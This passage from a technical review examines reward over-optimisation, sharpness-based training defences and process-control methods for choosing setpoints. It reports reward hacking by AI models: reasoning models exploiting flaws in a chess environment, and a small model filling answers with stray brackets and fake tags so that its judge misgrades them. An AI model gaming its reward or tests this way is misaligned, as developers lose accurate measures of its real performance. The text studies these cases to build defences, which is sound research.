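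The harm arises because the system can change attributes that the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system holds all of these attributes at their starting values, every gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in the true objective. They acknowledge that holding them fixed is difficult when nobody can list them. They also consider letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals.

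### How far the local analysis reaches

The recommender also shows how the local formula loses accuracy. If we measure distance from the best allocation as an angle along the surface where the budget is fully used, the true objective has a curvature of 20 at the optimum and the omission has a gradient of 10, so g²/(2H) predicts a loss of 2.5. The real loss is 5.9, because the proxy's optimum is 45 degrees away, where neither the parabola nor the straight-line error is a good approximation.

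With the coloured batter, the local formula correctly describes the nearby peak, but a maximiser does not stop there. It stays near the true optimum only if, for every distant option x,

E(x) − E(x_opt) < V(x_opt) − V(x) + ½ gᵀH⁻¹g.

In words, the proxy must not overrate any distant option by more than that option's shortfall in true value plus the small gain at the nearby peak. The gradient g and the curvature H contain no information about whether any distant option violates this condition.

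*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot find the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal, and without it the tail of the error distribution is unknown. It cites experiments by Bondarenko and colleagues in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were asked to beat a chess engine. The models often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, with a safety margin.

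Their argument is strongest where no better measure of true value exists. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for new reward models because they had a trusted score to compare with the proxy. A developer who pays for careful human judgement during training can watch for the same downturn. Such checks cover only the replies that people examine and the errors they notice. A developer can use them to detect that a policy has moved too far, but not to determine beforehand the size of the neighbourhood in which the local analysis holds.

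## Sharp peaks in the proxy reward, and training that avoids them

Some of the proxy's errors are visible in its shape, even when a developer cannot measure the true objective. From here on, sharpness is a property of the proxy reward.

Ackermann and colleagues base their training method on the assumption that true reward changes only gradually between similar replies. Under this assumption, a spike in the proxy reward is a sign of error. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and steers the policy towards replies that the reward model scores more accurately. Other defences improve the reward model or keep the policy near its starting point.

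### How much error a sharp pair implies

They measure a reward model's accuracy by its *Bradley–Terry loss*, which developers minimise when they fit the model to human comparisons. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the winning reply. A model that always predicts even odds has a loss of 0.69. A model that scores one reply two points above the other predicts an 88 per cent chance that the higher-scored reply wins, so its loss is 0.13 if that reply wins and 2.13 if it loses. Even the true reward has some Bradley–Terry loss, because annotators do not always pick the better reply, so the reward model's own error is the excess over that minimum.

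Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between replies. Two replies within a distance δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ, so the better one wins with a probability of at most σ(Lδ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the proxy puts one of them more than K points ahead, with K larger than Lδ, it predicts a win with a probability above σ(K). The predicted probability is therefore off by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ). An error of that size in a probability adds at least twice its square to the average loss, which gives

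excess Bradley–Terry loss ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P,

where P is the probability that two replies drawn from the policy form such a *sharp pair*, close together but more than K apart in proxy reward.

For example, suppose close replies differ by at most 0.2 points in true reward, and 5 per cent of pairs are close but more than two points apart in proxy reward. The predicted probability is then off by at least 0.88 − 0.55 = 0.33 on those pairs, and the excess loss is at least 0.011.

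P depends on the replies the policy writes, so training can lower P without changing the reward model. But the inequality gives only a lower bound on the error, and that bound is zero for a policy that produces no sharp pairs.

### From flat weights to flat outputs

Training changes weights, so the argument also needs flatness over the weights to imply flatness over the outputs. In the proof, the policy scatters its outputs around a mean, and a small change in the weights shifts that mean. If no such change lowers the expected proxy reward much, the proxy reward cannot be steep around the mean.

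Take a one-dimensional output with a scatter of 0.1 (one standard deviation), and a proxy whose slope changes by at most 1 per unit of output. Suppose small changes in the weights can move the mean by up to 0.5 units and reduce the expected proxy reward by at most 0.05. By Ackermann and colleagues' formula, the slope of the proxy at the mean is then at most

0.05/0.5 + 0.5/2 + 0.08 = 0.43.

The first term comes from the permitted fall in reward, the second from the change of slope over that distance, and the third from the average scatter. A pair counts as sharp if its outputs are within 0.1 of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than 0.1. That requires a slope above 1 somewhere between them, so at least one output must lie 0.57 units from the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens for fewer than one pair in ten million. If the weight changes could instead reduce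 the reward by 0.3, the slope could be as high as 0.93, and the guarantee would be useless because the formula would allow up to 97 per cent of pairs to be sharp.

A judge's whole-number marks break the assumption of a smooth proxy because they jump, for example from 3 to 4. Ackermann and colleagues suggest supplying the missing measure of distance between replies by comparing the network's internal representations of them, which might capture similarity of meaning, but they do not test this.

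### Gradient regularisation

*Gradient regularisation* is a training term that charges the policy for steepness. Let J be the expected proxy reward, as a function of the weights, and g its gradient. Training then maximises

J − (λ/2) ‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient (the *gradient norm*) and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

It may seem odd to penalise the gradient in order to avoid sharp peaks, because at the top of every peak, sharp or flat, the gradient is zero. The penalty works on the way up. With a single weight, the slope of the penalised objective is

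J′ (1 − λJ″),

where J′ and J″ are the first and second derivatives of J. At the foot of a peak the slope is still increasing, so J″ is positive and the penalty slows the climb. If J″ exceeds 1/λ, the sign flips and training moves away from the peak.

Suppose a reflection makes the bakery's camera give cakes baked at around 230 °C a bonus of up to two points. If the bonus follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, its second derivative reaches 89 at the foot of the curve, with temperature measured in units of ten degrees as before. With λ = 0.1, the factor 1 − λJ″ is then −7.9, and the penalty pushes the ovens away from the spike. If the standard deviation is twenty degrees, the factor is 0.98, and the penalty barely slows the ovens.

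Gradient regularisation does not move the proxy's peaks, because the penalty and its slope are both zero wherever g is zero. The camera's gentle bonus for browner crusts moves the fruit cake's peak to 215 °C with or without this penalty. A KL penalty, by contrast, moves the peak towards the reference policy. Gradient regularisation can influence which peak training reaches, but it does not reduce the loss at that peak.

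The gradient of the penalty involves the second derivatives of J, and for a network with a billion weights their matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. Ackermann and colleagues avoid the matrix with a finite difference, a method they take from supervised learning:

1. Sample replies, score them and compute the gradient g.
2. Move the weights a small step s against the gradient, to a point where the expected proxy reward is lower.
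3. Compute the gradient again at that point, using the same replies and scores. Call it g′.
4. Restore the original weights and update them in the direction g + λ(g′ − g)/s.

Gradient regularisation adds little to the running time because most of that time is spent generating text. In one set of mathematics experiments, sampling the answers took an average of 7.4 seconds per update, while the update itself took 0.06 seconds without gradient regularisation and 0.15 seconds with it.

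In those experiments λ and s were both 0.001. With these values, the formula in the last step reduces to g′, so training follows the gradient taken at the perturbed point. This is nearly the same as *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), an older method that also takes its gradient at a nearby point where the objective is worse, but keeps that point at a fixed distance.

Strictly, the second gradient should use fresh replies from the perturbed policy. When Ackermann and colleagues tried this on a model with a billion parameters, the win rate at λ = 0.001 fell from 58.4 to 49.3 per cent, which they attribute to the extra sampling noise. Using fresh replies did worse at three of the four strengths they tried, though it is hard to be sure with only one run per setting.

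### Summaries and reference resets

Their first experiments use TL;DR, a task in which models summarise Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments, a larger reward model (here with 8 billion parameters) stands in for the true objective. It labels the comparisons used to train the proxy and evaluates the final summaries.

They trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters using *reference resets*, a variant of the KL penalty that replaces the reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the proxy reward had levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness over the weights and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own summaries all fell. This fits the theory, but a common cause could explain why all three fell late in each cycle. A separate experiment on a Qwen2.5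 model with 0.5 billion parameters is more informative because it varied the strength of gradient regularisation directly. Stronger regularisation led to a lower Bradley–Terry loss, in some cases lower than before training.

Compared with a fixed reference, the resets raised the billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. Two other models had similar or smaller gains, and the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 82.5 to 82.0 per cent.

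Resetting the reference policy reached a higher true reward in the experiments than using a weaker fixed KL penalty, although the proxy rewards were similar. Gradually weakening the penalty closed only part of the gap. In theory, resets and a weaker penalty should have the same effect. Each round of training multiplies the probability of a reply by exp(r/β), so k rounds multiply it by exp(kr/β), as one round would with β/k. The difference must therefore come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues credit the flatter regions that training finds when it continues after the reward has levelled off. They also suggest that each new reference anchors the policy in a region where the reward model is good, which would help even if flatness did not matter.

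### Instructions and mathematics

They tested explicit gradient regularisation on two other tasks. AlpacaFarm consists of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, labelled the comparisons for the reward model and also judged the results against reference replies. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with known answers. Some runs rewarded correct answers by an exact check, and others used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that saw the correct answer and gave marks from 1 to 5. With either reward, the accuracy below comes from checking the answers to held-out problems. All the trained models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and figures are percentages.

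| Task and reward | Parameters | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
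| GSM8K, exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The runs with a judge show the clearest reward hacking. Without a penalty, the model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with an accuracy of 1.9 per cent, far below where it began. In the smaller model, the judge's marks rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. That model had learned to fill its answers with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which caused the judge to misgrade them. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so the hack sat on a sharp peak in this case at least. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse, though accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters was still eight points lower than with the exact check.

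The evidence comparing gradient regularisation with the KL penalty is weaker. In the GSM8K runs, Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without a penalty, but list only the lower one for the KL penalty. They used three random seeds only for the models with 0.5 billion parameters. On AlpacaFarm they tuned both penalties and repeated the procedure three times at 1.5 billion parameters. Gradient regularisation scored higher than the KL penalty all three times, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. The 6.4-point lead at 3 billion parameters comes from a single run, and no person judged any of these replies.

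The theory does not easily explain the exact-check rows, where the true reward is itself sharp. The proxy has no false peaks in correctness for training to avoid, yet gradient regularisation still added about three to four points. The formatting rewards may be part of the explanation. Formatting can earn up to 3 points, while a correct answer earns at most 2, and without a penalty the smaller model optimised format at the expense of accuracy.

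On MATH, a harder set of problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 57.6 per cent with gradient regularisation and 54.8 per cent without. After the first 250 steps, the unregularised model's accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent, while the regularised model's rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues call the drop a form of reward hacking, because the model kept improving on the easiest problems. But its answers to the easiest problems were rewarded for being correct, so the drop looks more like unstable or uneven learning, which a smoother optimiser could plausibly reduce for reasons unrelated to errors in the proxy.

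### Flat peaks that are wrong

Ackermann and colleagues concede that a proxy reward may have peaks that are flat but wrong. Gradient regularisation could then even cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be misleading. They say they know of no proxy rewards like this.

The verifier of Egashira and colleagues that accepted every answer containing "Certainly" comes close to being a case where the hack is a flat optimum. Once a policy opens all its replies with that word, small changes to the weights may ruin the arithmetic without lowering the reward. If a policy earns its reward by adding correctly, any change that spoils a few sums lowers its reward. The hack is therefore the flatter of the two optima, and a method that steers training towards flat optima should steer it towards the hack. Nobody seems to have tested gradient regularisation on such a verifier, though the experiment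 would be useful and need little compute.

More generally, whether a policy counts as a hack depends on what people wanted, which the training algorithm cannot access. There is no obvious reason why the policies people disapprove of should also be the ones that small weight changes disrupt. A policy that confuses a judge with stray brackets may need precise text, which would make it brittle. But flattery, padding or confident language raises a biased judge's scores across a huge range of replies. A reward model that slightly overrates every extra sentence has no sharp pairs, yet it can still push a policy far from the true optimum.

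The remaining question is empirical. A developer can investigate it by perturbing the weights of policies known to hack and policies known to be honest, then comparing how fast the reward falls in each case.

### Spikes in image rewards

The assumptions fit images better than text. Images are arrays of numbers, with a natural distance between any two images. A change too small to see cannot change how good a picture looks, so a reward model that responds strongly to such a change is wrong.

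*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) applies this to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise from a random starting pattern in many small steps. Because the reward model is a neural network, training can compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the image and use it to adjust the generator. Attackers use the same kind of gradient to fool image classifiers with invisible changes, and Kim and Sim interpret reward hacking as an attack of this kind, in which training produces the changes that fool the reward model.

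To remedy this, they replace the score of an image with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood around it. An image on a narrow spike then gets the low score of its surroundings, while an image on a broad plateau keeps most of its score. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so they move the image one short step in the direction that lowers the score fastest and use the score there. They also perturb the generator's weights in the same way, a method called sharpness-aware minimisation.

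To test the link between sharpness and quality, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the reward model HPSv2 and tracked how far one such step lowered the score. The bigger the drop, the lower the images scored on two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Like the TL;DR curves, these correlations were measured over a training run, in which many things change together.

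In the main experiments they added the method to four existing ways of training on HPSv2. ImageReward, which played no part in the training, rose in every case on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The largest improvement was for a method called AlignProp, on one of two sets of prompts:

| Score | Before training | AlignProp | AlignProp with flattened reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (trained on) | 23.57 | 24.93 | 32.02 |
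| PickScore | 20.55 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ImageReward | −0.069 | 0.032 | 0.528 |

Plain AlignProp shows mild reward hacking, since its training score rises while PickScore falls. But the flattened version also gains far more on the training score. AlignProp alone had barely raised that score, and a method that only stopped the generator from exploiting errors would be expected to lower it or leave it unchanged, so much of the improvement must come from better optimisation. The gains from flattening are smaller with stronger training methods. On Flux.1-dev, a large recent generator, ImageReward rose from 0.913 to 0.932 with one method and from 0.926 to 0.961 with another.

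Kim and Sim report that perturbing the image and perturbing the weights each improve every score, and that combining them helps most. Their figures support this with one exception: for a method called DRTune, perturbing only the weights slightly lowered both HPSv2.1 and PickScore. They give two values for DRTune's ImageReward with both perturbations, 1.452 in the main results and 0.903 in the text and the breakdown by component. The lower value is more plausible, given a starting value of 0.842.

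A panel of 17 people compared some of the images. They preferred the versions with the flattened reward in 57 to 65 per cent of comparisons for visual quality and in 57 to 68 per cent for how well the image matched the prompt. Kim and Sim describe the panel as too small for firm conclusions.

The evidence is mixed on whether flattening works only by keeping the generator close to where it started, as a KL penalty does. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, flattening reduced one training method's distance from the original generator from 76 to 49, but slightly increased another's, from 89 to 93.

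### Flat rewards in simulated robots

In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) train on the true objective rather than a proxy, and they want the policy to keep earning reward when its actions or surroundings change. In process control terms, they seek an optimum that tolerates implementation error.

Lee and Yoon first trained an agent to cross a plane with two obstacles and a narrow gap between them. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned the shortest path, which ran close to the obstacles, where a slightly wrong action leads to a collision. When they combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, the agent took a longer route with more room on either side. Small changes to the weights make an agent steer slightly differently, so only a route with some clearance keeps its reward.

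The main experiments used three simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. Lee and Yoon trained each method five times under normal conditions and then disturbed the robot. They also compared their method with adversarial training, in which a second agent learns to disturb the robot during training. The table gives average reward before and after some of these disturbances. The last row instead compares training without and with noise in the rewards.

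| Change | Robot | PPO | Adversarial training | PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the actions | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| Noise in the actions | Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| Torso 20% heavier | Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
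| Friction 12% lower | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
| Noise in training rewards | Walker2d | 4,780 → 2,204 | 4,388 → 3,085 | 5,120 → 4,226 |

When noise was added to actions in HalfCheetah, agents trained with PPO lost 69 per cent of their reward, while agents trained with sharpness-aware minimisation lost 24 per cent. The agents trained with sharpness-aware minimisation also scored higher before any disturbance, so it is a better training method here in general. Adversarial training worked about as well as sharpness-aware minimisation when the torso was heavier, and better at some extremes of friction.

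The noise in the last row averaged zero and didn't depend on what the robot did, so that row is less relevant to proxy rewards than it looks, though it looks the most relevant of all the rows. Errors of this type slow learning without moving the optimum. A systematic error, such as a bonus for leaning forward, would move it, but Lee and Yoon did not test one. Their results are good evidence that missing a flat optimum causes little loss, as the loss formula for implementation error also predicts, but they are little evidence of whether flat optima are more likely to be the right ones.

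Their theorem also has a gap. It considers a policy whose expected reward stays the same for all weight changes up to some size, and concludes that the policy tolerates changes in its actions up to a certain radius. But the formula for that radius, the size of the weight change multiplied by the gain from weights to actions, gives only an upper limit. A guarantee needs a lower limit, which would depend on the direction in which actions respond least to the weights. If that response is tiny, a reward can be very flat over the weights but steep over the actions. Ackermann and colleagues adopt this step from weight changes to action changes in their own proof.

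### Sharpness depends on how the weights are written

Another difficulty is that curvature depends on the gain. The same cake has a very different curvature when we measure the temperature on the oven door than when we measure it inside. Similarly, two sets of weights can describe the same policy but have very different curvatures.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, so only the product uv affects its output. Suppose also that the reward is −½(uv − 1)², which is highest when uv = 1. The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give identical outputs for every input. But the curvature in the steepest direction is u² + v², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. The second is therefore about fifty times as sharp as the first when sharpness is measured over the weights.

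Larger networks permit the same exchange between neighbouring layers when the function between them simply passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. (Lee and Yoon cite it, oddly, among works that favour flat minima.)

The objection also applies to training. In the example, the squared gradient norm away from the peak is the squared slope of the reward with respect to the output, times u² + v². Training can therefore reduce a gradient-norm penalty by evening out u and v, without changing the policy's behaviour. In practice, the results of Ackermann and colleagues' method depend on which parameters they perturb. They perturb only the main blocks of the network and leave out the layers that convert text to numbers and back. When they perturbed everything, the win rate on TL;DR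 at λ = 0.001 fell from 58.4 to 49.1 per cent, again with one run each.

One remedy is to scale each perturbation to the size of the weight it changes. A one per cent change in u or v then changes uv by one per cent in both settings, so the apparent difference in sharpness disappears. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) mentions a version of sharpness-aware minimisation that does this. It also measures flatness with noise scaled to the weights, but trains with the ordinary, unscaled perturbation.

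The objection is weaker when two networks start from the same weights and undergo similar training, since their layers are then likely to have similar scales. Lee and Yoon's method reduced the largest curvature from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah, and a change of scale alone is unlikely to explain both that drop and the gain in robustness. On Hopper the largest curvature fell only from 131 to 81, yet the way the robot coped with a heavier torso changed completely. Absolute curvature values mean little, and even ratios are only a rough guide to how much a policy can withstand.

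### Flatness and the variety of correct answers

Kim and colleagues apply sharpness-aware minimisation to language models that are rewarded for exactly correct answers. Training on such rewards makes a model repeat its most common correct solutions and stop producing rarer ones, which is the problem they address. All correct solutions earn the same reward, so this is an example of the ties that Xu analyses. Kim and colleagues do not study reward hacking.

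They measure the effect with Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all. Earlier studies had found that training can lower Pass@256 below that of the original model.

Every few steps, their method, Flat-RLVR, moves the weights to a nearby point where the objective is worse and uses the gradient there to update them. They describe it as the first use of sharpness-aware minimisation in this stage of language-model training, though Ackermann and colleagues' update in the mathematics experiments is similar. The table gives averages over three runs. The first three rows also average across five mathematics benchmarks, and the last row gives results on a set of short programming tasks. GRPO is a common training method that subtracts the average reward for a group of replies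 from the reward for each reply.

| Model | GRPO, Pass@1 | Flat-RLVR, Pass@1 | GRPO, Pass@256 | Flat-RLVR, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 56.7 | 54.5 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

The gains of about two points in mathematics are small next to the uncertainty. For the first model, the 95 per cent intervals are 64.8 ± 3.7 and 67.3 ± 3.0. But the gains recur across models, and Pass@256 also rose on average with two variants of GRPO. Another comparison shows that the gain comes from losing fewer of the problems the original model could solve. After ordinary training, the first model could no longer solve 6.3 per cent of the problems, all of which the original model had solved. With Flat-RLVR this share fell to 2.8 per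 cent. In programming, Flat-RLVR still covered less than the untrained model's 91.5 per cent, and it lost 2.2 points of ordinary accuracy.

The theory behind Flat-RLVR tracks the gap in log-probability between a common correct solution and a rare one, which an ordinary update tends to widen. To a first approximation, the perturbed gradient adds a correction to this update. The central proposition is that the gap widens no more than under ordinary training if the total correction is at least as large as the leftover terms. This condition almost restates the conclusion, so the proposition does not explain when flatness helps. More convincingly, measurements during training showed that the gap grew less with Flat-RLVR and that the rare correct solutions kept more of their probability.

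In this setting, the smoothing slows the policy's concentration on a handful of replies, as a KL penalty does. It does not help the policy avoid errors in the proxy, because the exact check has few. Kim and colleagues left out the KL penalty, arguing that it hinders exploration, and did not compare the two methods. When they applied the perturbation every five steps instead of every ten, the model solved more problems given many attempts but fewer on its first attempt.

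## Rules from process control for choosing what to control

Sharpness-aware training leaves the reward unchanged and searches for a flat region in it. Process engineers can instead make the optimum flatter by choosing a different quantity to hold constant. In 1998 Skogestad described this as turning an optimisation problem into a setpoint problem. The setpoint problem is routine once engineers have picked the right quantity, so most of the theory is about how to pick it.

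### Four requirements

Skogestad lists four requirements for a good controlled variable:

1. Its best value hardly moves when disturbances occur, which keeps the setpoint error small.
2. Engineers can measure and control it accurately, which keeps the implementation error small.
3. It responds strongly to the decision, so that even a large error in the variable means only a small error in the decision. This is the same as saying that the optimum is flat in the variable.
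4. If there are several controlled variables, they are not closely correlated.

The first requirement is that the best values of the controlled variables should stay the same when disturbances occur. Morari and colleagues wrote in 1980 that the variables themselves should ideally be independent of disturbances, but Skogestad objects that a controller has to detect disturbances through them. A thermostat, for example, adjusts an oven's gas only because the temperature has changed.

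Skogestad's counterexample is the sum of the fractions of three substances in a mixture, which is always 1. The sum meets the first two requirements, because its best value never changes and it could be measured perfectly. It is still useless to control because it fails the third, since nothing the operator does can change it.

Luyben also proposed choosing variables that keep the decision as steady as possible when disturbances occur. Skogestad instead aims to keep the loss steady. For example, a thermostat may have to open the gas valve a long way to keep an oven at 200 °C, but the cake bakes better than it would if the valve stayed still.

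### The scaled gain

The requirements often conflict, and Skogestad uses a toy example to show how to weigh them. The cost is (x − d)², where x is the decision and d is a disturbance between −1 and 1 that nobody measures directly. The best decision is x = d, and the curvature is 2. An operator can hold one of three variables at zero, which is its best value when d is zero:

0.1(x − d), 20x or 10x − 5d.

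Each has an implementation error δ of at most 1. If the operator holds 10x − 5d at zero with an error of δ, then x = 0.1δ + 0.5d. This differs from the best value of x by 0.1δ − 0.5d, and the loss is the square of that difference. The loss is largest when δ = 1 and d = −1, where it is 0.6² = 0.36.

The *scaled gain* combines the first three requirements in one number. It is the gain divided by the variable's expected error, which is the implementation error plus the distance the variable's best value can move. For 10x − 5d, the gain is 10, the implementation error is 1 and the best value moves by up to 5, so the scaled gain is 10/6, or about 1.67.

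| Variable held at zero | Gain | Movement of best value | Scaled gain | Worst loss, disturbance only | Worst loss, implementation error only | Worst loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1(x − d) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20x | 20 | 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.10 |
| 10x − 5d | 10 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The variable 0.1(x − d) would be ideal with perfect instruments, and 20x would be best without disturbances. The variable 10x − 5d is second best in each case but best when disturbances and implementation errors are both present. That result depends on their sizes. 20x would be better if the disturbances were less than a tenth as large as the implementation errors, and 0.1(x − d) would be better if the implementation errors were less than about a twentieth as large as the disturbances.

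With a single decision, the worst loss is the curvature divided by twice the square of the scaled gain. Here the curvature is 2, so the loss is 1/1.67² = 0.36, as in the table. Ranking variables by scaled gain therefore matches ranking them by worst-case loss, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

Dividing the gain by the expected error also stops a change of units from looking like an improvement, because the change multiplies both by the same factor.

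### Several decisions at once

The fourth requirement matters when a system has more than one decision. Suppose an oven has an upper and a lower heating element, and the baker installs two thermometers almost side by side. One notch on the upper element raises both readings by 1 unit. One notch on the lower element raises the first reading by 1 unit and the second by 1.1. Each thermometer responds well on its own, but the two respond in nearly the same way. If one thermometer reads a unit too high and the other a unit too low, a controller that holds both readings at their setpoints will set one element 21 notches too high and the other 20 notches too low.

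The *minimum singular value* of the gain matrix G detects this. It is the length of the smallest change in the controlled variables that a unit-length change in the decisions can produce. For the two thermometers it is about 0.05, so an error of length 1 in the readings can cause an error of about 20 notches in the settings. Skogestad's rule is to divide each variable by its expected error and choose the set of variables with the largest minimum singular value. For a single decision, the minimum singular value is the scaled gain.

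The decisions also need scaling so that a unit step in any direction causes the same loss. The ridge problem of Halvorsen and colleagues shows why. Its two measurements are almost perfectly correlated, so the minimum singular value is only 0.05 for holding the measurements, compared with 1 for setting the decisions directly. Setting the decisions directly therefore looks twenty times better, but its expected loss is 223, compared with 3 for holding the measurements.

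The comparison fails because it ignores the shape of the ridge. A one-unit error in the first measurement moves one decision by 9 units and the other by 10 in the opposite direction, but this large shift runs along the crest, so the loss is only 2. Multiplying the gain matrix by H^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the curvature matrix, corrects for this. The minimum singular value becomes 0.44 for the measurements and 0.05 for the decisions, which ranks them correctly. Close correlation is therefore harmful only when it amplifies errors in a direction where value falls steeply.

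The rule remains approximate even with the right scaling. It treats the errors in different controlled variables as independent, but one disturbance usually moves all their best values together. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala warn that the ranking can be misleading for this reason. Halvorsen and colleagues recommend the rule for quickly eliminating poor candidates.

### A reactor that defeats intuition

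For the final choice, Skogestad recommends computing the loss. An engineer defines the objective and its limits, lists the likely disturbances and implementation errors, and finds the optimum for each disturbance. The engineer then holds each candidate variable at its normal setpoint and calculates the loss in value from each disturbance and error.

Skogestad's worked example is a stirred tank in which substance A turns into the product, B, which then turns into C. If the liquid leaves the tank too soon, much of the A has not reacted, and if it stays too long, much of the B has become C. The operator chooses only the amount of liquid in the tank. When the feed is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent C, the share of B in the tank peaks at 20 per cent. Skogestad measures the loss in percentage points of B and accepts an average of 0.5.

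Holding the share of B at 20 per cent is a poor policy, even though B is the plant's product, because the share of B peaks at the optimum, so its gain there is zero. If the share of A in the feed drops to 60 per cent, the peak is 15 per cent and no amount of liquid will produce 20. If the feed is pure A, the peak is 25 per cent, and two different amounts of liquid give 20, one far too small and the other far too large.

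Skogestad compared eight candidates under five disturbances and one implementation error for each candidate. The disturbances were a slower feed, two changes in the share of A and a speed-up in each reaction. He repeated the calculation with B in place of C in the feed. In the table, a, b and c are the shares of the three substances in the tank. The two weighted sums stand for physical properties such as boiling point or viscosity.

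| Variable held constant | Average loss, feed of A and C | Average loss, feed of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Residence time (amount in tank ÷ feed rate) | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Amount in tank | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Share of A | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| a + 3b + 2c | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| Ratio of B to A | 0.74 | infeasible |
| a + 2b + 3c | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Share of C | 2.80 | 0.32 |
| Share of B | infeasible | infeasible |

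Skogestad expects most engineers to try to control some composition if they can measure one. With A and C in the feed, every composition variable exceeds the limit of 0.5, and a simple level measurement does better. With A and B in the feed, the share of A is best. He calls the ranking "almost reversed", a slight exaggeration because the share of B is useless in both cases and the share of A only moves from third place to first. But no variable stays within the limit for both feeds.

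He also finds the two best choices hard to explain physically, but the mass balances explain much of the difference. With A and C in the feed, the best residence time is one second whatever the share of A in the feed, while the best share of A in the tank varies between 30 and 50 per cent. With A and B in the feed, the best share of A in the tank is always 50 per cent, while the best residence time rises from 0.2 seconds to one second as the share of A in the feed goes from 60 to 100 per cent. The first requirement therefore favours controlling residence time in the first case and the share of A in the tank in the second. Few people would guess this without doing the algebra, so Skogestad's advice to calculate the losses still holds.

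The list of disturbances matters as much as the calculation. With A and C in the feed, holding the ratio of B to A constant causes no loss when the feed composition changes. An engineer who considered only that disturbance would choose to control that ratio. But doing so loses 1.4 points when the first reaction speeds up by 50% and 2.8 points when the second does.

### Combining measurements

A controlled variable can also be a weighted combination of several measurements. One example is 20x − 4(10x − 5d), which appeared earlier as a measurement of the gradient. It equals −20(x − d), so its best value is zero for every d.

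The *null-space method*, which Alstad and Skogestad published in 2007, finds such combinations systematically. Let y be the column of measurements, and let F be the column of distances by which their best values move per unit of disturbance. With several disturbances, F has one column for each. The controlled variables are c = Wy, where W contains the weights. (The control literature calls this matrix H, but here H is the curvature.) The method chooses W so that

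WF = 0.

The best values of the controlled variables then stay constant, at least for small disturbances, so the setpoint error disappears. This is possible whenever there are at least as many independent measurements as decisions and disturbances combined.

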